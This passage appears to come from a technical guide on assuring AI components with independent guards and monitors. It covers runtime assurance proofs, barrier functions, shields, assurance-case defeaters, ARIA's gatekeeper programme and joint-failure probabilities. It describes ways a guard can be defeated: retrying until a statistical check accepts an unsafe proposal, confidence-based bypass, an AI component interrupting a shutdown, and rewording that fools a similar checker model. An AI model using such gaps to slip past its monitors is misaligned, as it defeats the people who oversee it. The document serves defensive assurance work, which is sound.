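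Disagreements between sensors also help identify the cause of an unexpected reading. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that if only the front cameras contradict the prediction, the cameras are probably at fault, perhaps because the sun is dazzling them. If many different sensors contradict it, the world has probably changed. The system could also keep two possibilities open, such as an object being a pedestrian or a cyclist, and choose an action that is safe for both. These methods give a reviewer better reasons to trust the local model, but Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence in it and keep the emergency guard.

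### Whether a guard is the right control

A reviewer may conclude that the system needs something other than a guard. The University of York's white paper on guardrails sets out a five-level hierarchy of controls, with examples that include stall protection in aircraft and the treatment of sepsis. Workplace safety uses similar hierarchies, in which the best control is to eliminate the hazard, followed by substituting something less dangerous, adding engineered protection, relying on procedures and, last, giving people protective equipment.

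Stall protection is engineered because it limits how far the aircraft's nose can rise, regardless of who or what is flying. If an AI component recommended drug doses for patients with sepsis, a fixed cap on the dose would also be engineered protection, while requiring a doctor to approve each dose would be a procedure. The cap still works when the doctor is tired, although it cannot ensure that a permitted dose is right for the patient. Similarly, the mechanical stop on the coolant valve ranks above the guard because it removes the hazard of a closed valve instead of detecting the consequences.

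York also warns against relying on a model to guard itself. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the flaw is in the design, because guardrails trained into a language model use the same understanding of the conversation as the rest of the model. A misunderstanding therefore affects both, and it is hard to argue that the two are independent or even different. Such guardrails may still help, but nobody can give assurance of how much.

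The safety argument depends on which control the design uses. The simplest of Adelard's three alternative claims is that the system can tolerate whatever the AI does, but it is easy to make this claim too quickly. For example, an AI component that only analyses logs cannot trip a reactor itself, but its analysis could lead an operator to do so. Prevention is the claim that needs a guard, so the five questions apply to it directly.

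The claim that the AI removes larger risks than it introduces rests on a British legal test, under which operators must reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator would have to compare the AI with realistic alternatives, including conventional equipment, and show that the remaining risk is tolerable. Adelard expects real cases to mix the claims, with guards preventing some hazards and the AI's benefits justifying the rest. A reviewer should check which hazards the case justifies by the AI's benefits, because that argument could otherwise be used for every hazard the guard fails to cover.

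Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) offers a quick way to judge how much trust a nuclear application would need, by relating the consequences of a failure to how easily a person or system would detect it.

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

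A failure counts as detectable if, when it happens or soon after, a conventional monitor would easily catch it or a person would find it obvious. It counts as undetectable if finding it would take in-depth human analysis, or if the output is wrong but plausible. Such a failure would probably go unnoticed until it began to affect other parts of the plant. The table shows why a guard is more useful for some AI components than for others. A controller that sends a valve to an absurd position is much easier to guard than a program that writes convincing but mistaken maintenance advice.

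Adelard leaves out how often failures happen, because this is hard to estimate for AI, so a component that fails daily can fall in the same cell of the table as one that fails once in a decade. Detecting a failure "soon after" it happens may also be too late. If it takes a minute to notice that the coolant valve has closed at full load, the failure counts as detectable, but the vessel has already overheated. Adelard treats the ability to control and recover from a failure as a separate risk factor, which a reviewer has to add to the table.

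### Writing the argument down

A design that looks feasible still needs an assurance case. Bloomfield and colleagues provide a template for a learned sensor, such as a camera system that recognises objects, combined with a guard. The top claim is that the whole system has a required safety property. Three claims support it: the sensor meets its own requirements, the guards detect when the system is leaving its permitted region, and the recovery action brings it back.

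Even if all these claims are true, the system could still be unsafe. The guards might detect only departures that the sensor never causes, or the recovery action might work only from states that the system has already left. The template therefore includes a *side claim*, which has to justify why the sensor, guards and recovery action together produce the required property. Bloomfield and colleagues say that the structure of the case is unremarkable and that the reasoning in this side claim is what matters.

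How much the guards must contribute depends on the sensor. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest, as a plausible claim for the technology of the time, that a tracking system identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least one second. The rest of the system must then deal with the other 20%, and with anyone visible for less than a second.

The template requires a separate argument for each of the environment, health and behaviour guards, showing that it is feasible, has the right requirements and works as designed. A health guard that slightly alters the input can reveal an unstable answer, but it is unsuitable for detecting an unfamiliar object, because slightly altered pictures of the object may all produce the same wrong answer. Analysing the design would be enough to reject an assurance case that used this guard to support a claim about unfamiliar objects.

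Bloomfield and colleagues keep AI out of the guards and the recovery action, so that specifications, design documents and ordinary test reports can support most claims about them. A light sensor that detects darkness is easy to test on a bench. A guard that relies on statistics also needs trials and simulations, probably with more varied data than the developers used to validate the AI component. Some confidence measures come with mathematical proofs, but the assurance case then needs evidence that the proofs' assumptions hold.

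Reviewers then look for defeaters. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a test in which the coolant guard failed to trip. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as learning that nobody had calibrated the thermometer used in a successful test. Bloomfield and colleagues collected defeaters at workshops with specialists in defence and autonomous systems. The table lists some of these with their suggested remedies and illustrative examples.

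| Defeater | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor and guard are too similar | Both depend on satellite positioning and lose it in a tunnel | Use a different kind of input and a separate computer, or allow for the dependence in the confidence claimed |
| The guard is sometimes too slow | Checking a crowded street takes longer than checking an empty one | Simplify the guard and raise an alert when it struggles to keep up |
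| The guard is overzealous | A car brakes for a plastic bag and is hit from behind | Weigh false alarms against misses, and simulate the wider system early |
| The system leaves its permitted region unnoticed | A drone enters fog that its monitor cannot detect | Define the region better, restrict operation, or make detection an explicit part of the case |
| Nobody can fully verify a learned guard | A neural network decides whether an image is unusual | Use only algorithms that can be verified, or claim a level of reliability instead of correctness |
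| The monitor goes out of date | An update changes the AI component's normal behaviour | Manage changes to the guard and the AI component together |

The remedies vary in strength. Using a separate computer removes one shared cause of failure, whereas claiming reliability instead of correctness removes none, although it may make the case more honest. The list of defeaters is only as complete as the workshops were, and finding defeaters systematically was still a research problem. The template also deliberately leaves out what happens when a person has to take over from a failed guard, which is a large gap.

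### What the international standards add

Reviewers could judge an architecture more easily if they had an agreed standard to check it against. ISO/IEC TR 5469 summarises risk factors, methods and processes, and also covers using AI to design safety functions. However, it is a technical report, so it does not impose requirements.

Its planned successor, the technical specification TS 22440, should be more useful here because its scope explicitly includes architectures. It has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples of application. While it has been in draft, designers have had to justify their own choice of architecture. Even with a finished standard, they would still have to work out whether a particular thermometer and valve share a cause of failure.

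### Three designs under review

The coolant guard does well, but a careful reviewer would still ask for changes to the design. The unsafe condition is a temperature, the guard has its own thermometer, and a trip at 330 °C leaves time for the shutdown. However, if the plant is a reactor, the coolant valve must be open after the shutdown for the recovery action to work. A valve that jams shut would therefore both cause the dangerous temperature rise and prevent the recovery, even if the thermometer and logic worked perfectly. A separate cooling path with its own valve would solve this. The reviewer should also ask at what temperature the process normally runs. If it is most efficient at 325 °C, small fluctuations will keep tripping the guard, and the operators may want to turn it off.

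Whether the car's guard can be assured depends on how much the designer claims for it. Suppose an emergency brake uses radar to prevent forward collisions on highways at up to 80 miles an hour, or about 36 metres a second. If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 80 metres to stop, plus another 18 metres if the guard takes half a second to react. The radar must therefore reliably detect a stationary obstacle almost 100 metres away, which engineers can test. On ice the car might manage only 2 metres per second squared and need about 320 metres to brake to a stop, so the designer must either forbid operation on ice or lower the maximum speed.

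The brake could pass review on that basis, but a claim that the car avoids pedestrians in a city could not, because the guard would have to recognise people and predict what they will do. The guard's designer could add a second learned perception system and argue from the differences between the two, but that would give weak assurance at best.

A language model whose answers are checked by a similar model is even harder to assure. Nobody can define harmful text precisely enough to measure it without AI. The checker receives the same conversation as the model it checks, and if the two had similar training, a rewording that makes one fail may well make the other fail too. The safe state is the only easy part of the design, and it is easy only for a chatbot, not for an agent.

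Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a checker outside the language model that interprets the conversation in a different way, and they rate this design as weakly assured. That rating looks generous, because they do not count a comparable design in a car, with two separate local models, as assured at all. The reviewer can still suggest improvements, such as a checker from a different model family, which would share fewer weaknesses with the language model, or conventional software that limits what an agent can change. Narrowing the system's job also helps. A medical adviser has no need to explain how to make chemical weapons, so its designers can block the whole subject. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that people can list the hazards of a specific application like this, whereas a general-purpose model could be put to almost any use.

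### What analysis on paper cannot establish

Design analysis is better at finding reasons to reject a system than at showing that it is safe. One shared sensor can be enough to reject a design, but a reviewer who finds no flaws may have overlooked a hazard. This is especially likely with AI because, as Adelard notes, AI systems often reach their goals in ways that neither developers nor operators anticipated. An automatic monitor or a supervisor may even mistake an unusual but correct plan for a failure and intervene.

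The numbers in the analysis also need evidence from outside it. If the coolant temperature can rise faster than the designers assumed, or the shutdown takes longer, the trip at 330 °C may come too late. Nobody can work out from the drawings how often a new AI component will close the valve at the wrong moment, or how often a guard with learned perception will miss a pedestrian. Even if the drawings show two thermometers in separate pipes, somebody has to check on site that the installers put them there.

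## Mathematical proof: what can be guaranteed and on which assumptions

A mathematical proof can cover every valve setting that an AI component might choose, which is more than a reviewer could check individually. The strongest guarantee is that a system which starts in a certain set of safe states will stay in that set whatever the AI component outputs. This holds even if the component is badly trained, faulty or malicious, and the proof doesn't require inspecting it. The proof does depend on assumptions about everything else, and when the guarantee fails, it is usually because one of them is false.

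### Invariant sets and the moment to switch

A set of states is *forward invariant* if a system that starts anywhere in it never leaves. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) defines safety as forward invariance. The set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet is usually not invariant, because it includes some that *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes as apparently safe but doomed.

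The proof therefore uses the smaller safe set from runtime assurance, *S*, from which the backup can still keep the system safe. Under the switching condition, the backup takes over unless every state that a command could lead to by the next check is also in *S*.

The proof is by induction, starting with the system in *S*. At each check, either the guard allows the command and the next state is also in *S*, or the backup takes over from a state in *S*, where it can still keep the system safe. This holds for any command, so the proof does not depend on how the AI component works.

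### The coolant guard as a proof

Suppose an upgrade gives the coolant plant a thermometer accurate to 3 °C and a shutdown that stops the heating within five seconds. The limit is still 350 °C and the fastest heating is still 2 °C a second. The temperature can rise by 10 °C after the trip, and the thermometer may read 3 °C too low, so the guard must trip at a reading of

350 − 3 − 10 = 337 °C.

The proof that this is early enough uses the highest temperature the vessel could still reach, *T* + 2*r*, where *T* is the true temperature and *r* is the number of seconds the shutdown still needs (5 before the trip). When the thermometer reads 337 °C, the true temperature is at most 340 °C, so *T* + 2*r* is at most 350 °C. During the shutdown, *T* rises by at most 2 °C each second while *r* falls by one, so *T* + 2*r* cannot increase. The heating stops when *r* reaches zero. The states in which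 *T* + 2*r* is at most 350 °C therefore form an invariant set.

Now suppose the operator installs a new AI component that controls the chemical feed as well as the valve, and the two together can heat the vessel at 4 °C a second. The guard still trips at 337 °C and the shutdown still takes five seconds. During the shutdown, the vessel heats by another 20 °C, from a true temperature of 340 °C to 360 °C.

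An engineer who tested the guard on its own would find no fault, because the false assumption is about what the AI component can do to the plant. With the new component, the guard would have to trip at 327 °C, which leaves a margin of only 2 °C if the process runs best at 325 °C.

### Barrier functions: slowing the approach to the edge

A guard does not have to wait for the last safe moment and then shut everything down. With a *control barrier function*, it limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set. Engineers choose a function *h* of the state *x* that is positive inside the set, zero at the edge and negative outside. A classical result, Nagumo's theorem, is that the set is invariant if and only if *h* is never decreasing at the edge. But a guard that acted only there would have to act abruptly, so Ames and colleagues impose a condition everywhere in the set:

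*ḣ*(*x*) ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*)).

Here *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes over time, and *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. *h* is allowed to fall quickly far from the edge, only slowly near it, and not at all at the edge itself.

Suppose the coolant guard knew the exact temperature and could adjust the valve instantly. With *h* = 340 − *T* and *α*(*h*) = 0.1*h*, it would allow heating of up to 2 °C a second at 320 °C, 1 °C a second at 330 °C and 0.1 °C a second at 339 °C. The temperature could approach 340 °C but never pass it. If engineers changed the factor from 0.1 to 0.05, the guard would start to restrict the AI component at 300 °C instead of 320 °C. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats this factor as a setting that can make the check more permissive or make it intervene earlier.

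The guard also has to decide what to do with a command that breaks the condition. The usual filter, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets out compactly, picks the permitted command *u* closest to the AI component's command *u*_AI:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*_AI‖² subject to *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*αh*(*x*), where *α* is now a fixed positive number.

A command that already meets the condition passes unchanged. Ames and colleagues simulated a similar scheme on adaptive cruise control. If the driver sets a speed higher than that of the car in front, the controller overrides the set speed to keep a safe distance. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the commands vary smoothly enough to avoid chattering. However, their mathematics assumes continuous time, which a computer that checks the state at intervals only approximates.

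The method works only if, in every state of the safe set, at least one available command meets the condition. For a car, this depends on how hard it can brake. Finding a suitable *h* by hand is generally difficult. The filter can also keep a system safe but prevent it from completing its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how filters can introduce unwanted resting points and endless cycles. For example, a robot on its way to the far side of an obstacle might stop in front of it and stay there.

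### Shields: rules about sequences

Some safety rules concern the order of events, which is awkward to express with a single number like *h*. Engineers can write such rules in *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. A program can then construct a guard, called a *shield*, that enforces the rules.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a 100-litre hot water tank whose inlet valve an AI component controls. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. With steps of one second, part of the specification reads:

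G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close).

The second half means that whenever the valve is open and then closes, it stays closed for two more steps. Engineers must also supply a rough model of the tank. Here, 1 to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out.

The program treats the problem as a game against the plant. At each turn the plant may change the water level in any way the model allows, and the controller chooses a valve setting. The program works backwards from the states that break a rule and removes every state from which the plant could force a breach. The remaining states form the *winning region*, an invariant set like *S*. The shield permits an action only if it keeps the system in that region whatever the plant does next.

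The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could raise the level from 93 litres to 99. Nobody has to work out this limit by hand, which helps when the rules are more complicated. The shield also interferes as little as possible, because it forbids an action only if the plant could then force a breach.

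A similar approach can guard AI agents that use software tools. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) defines a gate that allows, blocks or replaces each action an agent proposes, based on that action, the agent's earlier actions and scores from automated judges. The gate is *sound* if no series of proposals can lead to a breach of the rules, and *transparent* if it never alters a series that complies with them. This kind of proof works well for a rule such as "never delete a backup before making a new one", provided the record of actions is accurate. It works less well for a rule against harmful advice, because the gate would have to rely on a judge's score, which can be wrong.

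### When the guarantee survives a new AI component

Developers update AI components often, so operators would like a safety case that does not change with each update. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is possible. The guarantee requires that the AI component can act only through the guard, that engineers have verified the backup, and that every action the guard would accept is safe. Simplex, barrier functions and shields all meet the last requirement if the guard knows the true state and has a correct model.

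Many guards instead check one proposal at a time, and Wan and colleagues find that repeated tries make such a guard more likely to accept an unsafe proposal. Suppose a statistical check wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals. If the AI component tries again after each rejection, and the errors are independent, the chance that the guard accepts an unsafe proposal within *k* tries is 1 − 0.95^*k*. That is 40% for ten tries and 92% for fifty. The AI component does not need to be malicious, since planning software normally retries after a rejection. A tester who measured the guard's error rate on single proposals would correctly report 5%, but that figure badly understates the risk when the AI component can retry.

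Skipping the guard's check whenever the AI component reports high confidence can do even more damage, because a component that always reports high confidence is never checked.

### What the proofs assume

The table takes the coolant proof, with its trip at 337 °C, and makes one assumption false at a time.

| Assumption | In the coolant plant | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The model of the plant is right | The temperature rises by at most 2 °C a second | At 4 °C a second, it can reach 360 °C |
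| The sensors are accurate enough | The thermometer reads at most 3 °C too low | If it reads 6 °C too low, the temperature can reach 353 °C |
| The guard acts in time | The heating stops within five seconds, including the wait for the next reading | After seven seconds, the temperature can reach 354 °C |
| The backup works | The shutdown removes the heat | If a reactor's coolant valve jams shut, the temperature keeps rising |
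| There is no way round the guard | The AI component cannot interrupt a shutdown | It restarts the feed and the heating continues |
| The safety property is complete | Only overheating does harm | The shutdown cools the vessel so fast that it cracks, without ever exceeding 350 °C |

A proof cannot show that these assumptions hold, so engineers need other evidence for each one, such as calibration records for the thermometer and timing tests for the shutdown. In the shield's game, Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work in a plant that matches the model. If the real tank could fill at 3 litres a second, it could overflow even though the proof would still be correct.

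One precaution is to monitor the assumptions. The coolant guard could also trip whenever the temperature rises faster than 2 °C a second. This would help if the fast heating began at 300 °C. But if the AI component held the vessel at a true 339 °C and then began to heat it at 4 °C a second, even an immediate trip would let the temperature reach 359 °C. By the time the guard could detect the fast heating, too little margin would remain to deal with it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also notes that some verified properties cannot be monitored directly while the system runs.

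Completeness may be the hardest assumption to check, because the mathematics does not show when a rule is missing. Cano and colleagues address one common omission: a rule that a car must not hit a wall does not limit how hard it may brake, and violent braking can also injure people. They extend shields to enforce limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), though someone must still specify those limits. The shields must store two past positions to limit acceleration and three to limit jerk, and Cano and colleagues prove that less memory would not be enough.

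### Proofs about neural controllers

Researchers have also begun to build the guarantee into the neural network. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) adds a layer that changes any output that would break the constraints to one that satisfies them. The network can then train for performance alone, because safety no longer depends on what it learns. On benchmarks with a *double integrator*, an object that a controller moves by setting its acceleration, the networks stayed safe in 100% of cases within the verified sets and performed better than existing formal methods. This is a proof about a neural controller, but for a very simple system whose state the controller knows exactly.

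Neural networks can also help find the proof. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, trains a network to act as a certificate, a function such as *h* whose existence establishes the property. Training uses only samples, so a solver then checks that the certificate holds for the full model. The solver would reject an invalid certificate, so nobody has to trust the network that proposed it. The guarantee still depends on how well the model describes the real plant.

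### When the guard depends on learned perception

The only fact the coolant proof needs about the thermometer is that it reads at most 3 °C too low. No comparable limit exists for a camera whose images a neural network interprets. The network might estimate distances to within half a metre on every test image and then fail to detect a fallen cyclist. Without a limit on the error, the camera's output cannot establish that the car is in a safe state, so the proof no longer covers a guard that relies on the camera, as in the perception problem.

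Verifying the network is not a practical way to get such a limit. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) report in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that methods for proving a network's answers stable can handle only a limited number of neurons, or changes to a limited number of inputs. They also think failures are too easy to find for anyone to argue that a network might be perfect, an argument engineers can sometimes make for simple software.

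They propose statistical guarantees instead. The quantity to bound is the network's *generalisation error*, which is the total probability, in operation, of the inputs it gets wrong:

*G* = Σ *p*(*x*) × [1 if the network is wrong on *x*, otherwise 0].

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that input *x* occurs. Bensalem and colleagues equate the formula's value with the probability of failure on demand, so a bound on that probability may no longer hold if *p*(*x*) changes, for example when the car moves to a snowier city. The formula also counts all errors equally, so mistaking a bus for a lorry counts as much as missing a pedestrian. Bensalem and colleagues want to combine such guarantees with analysis of the whole system, but they leave open whether and how guarantees for the parts can be combined into a guarantee for the whole.

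Wan and colleagues offer a way to do this. Their guard keeps a set of all the states that the system might be in, given the sensor data, and allows only actions that are safe in every one of them. If the guard makes this check by fixed calculation, the probability of a safety violation is at most

Γ + *η*,

where Γ is the chance that the true state is ever outside the set during the run, and *η* is the chance that the design analysis, including the analysis of the backup, fails to hold.

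The word "ever" makes Γ demanding. Suppose a car's perception is right in 99.99% of images and the guard checks ten images a second. An hour's drive has 36,000 images, so on average 3.6 will be wrong. Adding up the error probabilities gives an upper limit above 100% on the chance of at least one error, which guarantees nothing. Confidence also falls when a guard combines several measurements. If it tracks thirteen independent quantities, each with 95% confidence, all thirteen are within their ranges only 51% of the time.

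A statistical limit may also reintroduce a dependence on the AI component. Suppose engineers calibrate the perception system on drives with a cautious planner and then install a faster one. The new planner takes the car into different situations, where perception may be worse. Wan and colleagues warn that calibration on one version of the system does not by itself carry over to others. If it does not carry over, the operator loses much of the benefit of a proof that holds for any AI component.

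No method of this kind can reliably separate safe situations from unsafe ones that look identical to the sensors. Suppose a car's sensors cannot distinguish a dry road from an icy one, and high speed is safe only on the dry road. A guard that allows high speed on ice no more than 1% of the time must then refuse it on the dry road at least 99% of the time. Wan and colleagues prove in general that when two such situations look exactly the same, the chance of wrongly allowing the action plus the chance of wrongly refusing it is at least 1. The total can be lower if the sensors partly distinguish the situations. Better software cannot get around this limit, but a new sensor could, and so could a lower speed or a ban on driving in freezing weather.

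### Safeguarded AI and the "gatekeeper"

The most ambitious public attempt to apply proof to advanced AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI meant to keep an autonomous AI agent within agreed limits. Advanced AI models would help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of what counts as safe, for instance that the probability of serious harm stays below a stated figure. They would also search for a proof that the agent meets the specification. A separate, formally verified program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it.

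The plan was to demonstrate this on physical systems such as electricity grids. In April 2025, the University of Oxford reported that nine British teams were working on safety-critical applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*).

Dalrymple then cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised machine learning, because ordinary advanced models seemed likely to acquire the necessary abilities soon, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA also dropped a planned second call for physical applications and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead. ARIA explains there that AI had advanced faster than expected, which disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

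In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme has moved the £18 million once meant for machine learning into open-source tools that AI agents can use to produce checked proofs. Software is a sensible place to start because an earlier American programme showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard.

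ARIA changed direction because of the pace of AI, not because a proof failed, so none of this shows that the gatekeeper cannot work. But the change leaves the gatekeeper largely untested on the physical systems for which Dalrymple proposed it. Making proofs easier to produce also would not remove the assumptions in the table. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and one of its later aims is still to produce a physical system whose main controller, monitor and backup have a joint certificate.

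## Probability models: how failures of the AI and the guard combine

A proof can show that the coolant vessel stays below 350 °C as long as certain assumptions hold. But thermometers drift and valves jam, so the people who approve the plant also want to know how many accidents to expect. The basic calculation adds three terms:

accident rate = demand rate × chance that the guard misses a demand
\+ rate of accidents from hazards the guard does not cover
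\+ rate of accidents that interventions cause.

Suppose the AI component in the coolant plant causes four demands a year and the guard misses one demand in a thousand, which gives 0.004 accidents a year. A corrosive leak, which no thermometer would detect, might cause another 0.002. The guard shuts the plant down about six times a year, four times correctly and twice spuriously, and if one shutdown in 2,000 bursts a pipe, shutdowns add 0.003. The total is 0.009 accidents a year, or about one every 110 years, and 0.005 would remain even if the guard never missed a demand.

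The terms also affect one another. If engineers lower the trip temperature, the guard will miss fewer demands but will shut the plant down more often when nothing is wrong. A shutdown in one system can create a demand in another. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC), gives the example of an AI system that analyses maintenance data from a reactor's turbine and decides which work the operator can skip. With less maintenance, the turbine may trip spuriously more often, and the reactor then has to trip as well. The AI system can therefore increase the demands on the reactor's protection without controlling the reactor.

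### Why multiplying the failure rates gives the wrong answer

When the AI component causes the demands, the first term is the rate at which the AI component and the guard fail together. If each fails on one occasion in a thousand, they fail together on one occasion in a million only if their failures are independent. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reviews experiments in which researchers had several versions of a program developed separately. The experiments showed that one cannot assume such versions fail independently.

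Eckhardt and Lee had explained why in 1985: some demands are harder than others, whoever writes the program. Littlewood and Miller extended the idea in 1989 to systems that different methods produce. For each condition *x*, let *θ*_A(*x*) be the chance that the AI component fails and *θ*_B(*x*) the chance that the guard fails. If the failures are independent within each condition, then

P(both fail) = *P*_A × *P*_B + Cov(*θ*_A, *θ*_B).

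*P*_A and *P*_B are the average failure rates, weighted by how often each condition occurs. The covariance is positive if the conditions that are hard for the AI component also tend to be hard for the guard. In Eckhardt and Lee's original model, each demand is equally hard for both programs, so the covariance cannot be negative.

Suppose a car drives in fog 1% of the time, and both its AI component and its guard rely on cameras.

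| Conditions | Share of occasions | AI component fails | Guard fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Fog | 1% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average | | 0.00599 | 0.00299 | 0.001001 |

The true probability that both components fail is about 0.001, which is 56 times the roughly 0.000018 obtained by multiplying the two averages. Covariance accounts for almost all of the true figure. The guard fails 0.3% of the time overall but 17% of the time when the AI component fails, because most AI failures happen in fog, where the guard also fails more often. Sampling ordinary driving would measure the 0.3% rate rather than the 17% rate that safety depends on.

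The table also shows that keeping the car out of fog would cut the joint failure probability about a thousandfold, while making the guard ten times better in clear weather would cut it by less than 0.1%.

Suppose the guard uses radar instead. It works as well in fog as in clear weather, but fails 20% of the time in a different 1% of conditions, such as tunnels, where the AI component fails no more often than usual. Both average failure rates stay the same, but the joint failure rate falls to about 0.000008, less than half of what multiplying them predicts. Two systems with the same averages can therefore have joint failure rates that differ by a factor of 125.

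An assessor would need to know the covariance, which Littlewood and Rushby say is usually unknown and hard to estimate. Engineers can name and forecast fog, but they may be unable to do either for the conditions that confuse two neural networks. Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to assume that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands will together fail once in 100 million. They add that difficult cases do not seem to become rarer as engineers examine more of them.

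A second, different system can still help. Littlewood and Rushby cite experiments in which diversity brought considerable benefits on average. They also cite Airbus flight controls, which by 2012 had flown for very many hours with apparently no critical failure in the systems the designers had made diverse. But an average benefit across many programs does not give a figure for the guard on a particular car.

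### How an update to the AI component can mislead

Since the guard's failure rate depends on the mix of demands, a new AI component can change it even if the guard stays the same. Suppose the original AI component in a plant causes ten demands a year and the guard misses 0.1% of them, which gives 0.01 accidents a year. An update cuts the demands to two a year, but the guard now misses 2% of them, so the accident rate rises to 0.04 a year.

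This could happen if the guard catches every slow temperature rise but misses one fast rise in ten. The original AI component caused 9.9 slow rises and 0.1 fast ones a year. The new one causes 1.6 slow rises and 0.4 fast ones, so the developers can truthfully report 80% fewer dangerous situations. An operator who combined the new demand rate with the guard's old overall miss rate would predict 0.002 accidents a year, one twentieth of the actual rate of 0.04.

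A higher miss rate does not always mean more accidents. If the update had removed eight slow rises and left the fast ones alone, the guard would miss 0.5% of demands instead of 0.1%, because it would have fewer easy demands to catch, but the accident rate would stay at 0.01. An operator therefore has to estimate both the demand rate and the miss rate again after each update, since neither is a safe measure of progress without the other.

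### A guard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. The case came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so it was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. An assessor might reasonably think that its design probably had no faults, but could not be certain.

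Littlewood and Rushby call such a system *possibly perfect*. "Perfect" means only that no design fault will cause a critical failure, however long the system runs. It doesn't cover failures from worn-out parts, for which engineers have better-established methods.

The same reasoning works for an AI component with a simple guard. A perfect guard would catch every failure of the AI component, so an accident requires both that the AI component fail and that the guard be imperfect. Therefore

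P(accident on a given occasion) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B,

where *p*_A is the chance that the AI component fails on that occasion and *p*_B is the chance that the guard is imperfect. The bound is pessimistic, because it treats an imperfect guard as if it missed every demand.

The two probabilities can be multiplied because *p*_B is the probability that the guard's design has a fault, and whether it has one doesn't change from one occasion to the next. Fog can make the AI component fail, but it can't put a fault into the guard's logic. Once the assessor has fixed both probabilities, a failure of the AI component is therefore no evidence about whether the guard is perfect.

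This makes *p*_B very different from a probability of failure on demand, even when the numbers are equal. Suppose a plant has four demands a year for 50 years, or 200 in all. If the guard has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of missing each demand, the chance that it misses at least one is 18%. If there is instead a one-in-a-thousand chance that the guard is imperfect, the chance that it ever misses one is at most 0.1%. That limit would still hold if the AI component caused 20,000 demands. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) notes that the probability of perfection is a lower limit on the chance of surviving any period without failure, however long. The drawback is that if the guard has a fault, a company that installs it in a hundred plants installs the same fault in all of them.

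The limit holds only if the guard is perfect against the demands it will face. Even an unchanged coolant guard stops being perfect when a new AI component can heat the vessel faster than the guard's designers assumed.

Assessors also do not know *p*_A and *p*_B exactly, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If the AI component fails a test because its developers misunderstood the plant, the guard's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C* for everything that could defeat both together:

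P(accident on a given occasion) ≤ *C* + *P*_A × *P*_B,

where *P*_A and *P*_B are now the assessor's best estimates. For a well-designed system of the Sizewell kind, they consider one in 100,000 plausible for *C*, one in a thousand for *P*_A and one in a hundred for *P*_B. This gives about two in 100,000. Better figures for the two systems would not help much. With one in 10,000 for each, their product would be one in 100 million, but *C* would still hold the total above one in 100,000. British nuclear practice has a similar limit, because its guidance recommends that nobody claim a probability below one in 100,000 for common-cause failure.

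The guard must also be simple enough for the claim to be believable. Formal verification and close analysis can support a small *P*_B, and Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. But if a test reveals a single failure, the guard is not perfect, and the developers must replace it. Bloomfield and Rushby reserve such claims for strongly assured guards that do not use AI for perception or action. A camera-based pedestrian detector will certainly fail sometimes, so the bound does not help and the assessor needs the covariance again.

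### The price of spurious interventions

These bounds count only missed demands. To include the cost of spurious interventions, Littlewood and Rushby use rates instead of probabilities and give an upper limit on the risk per unit of time:

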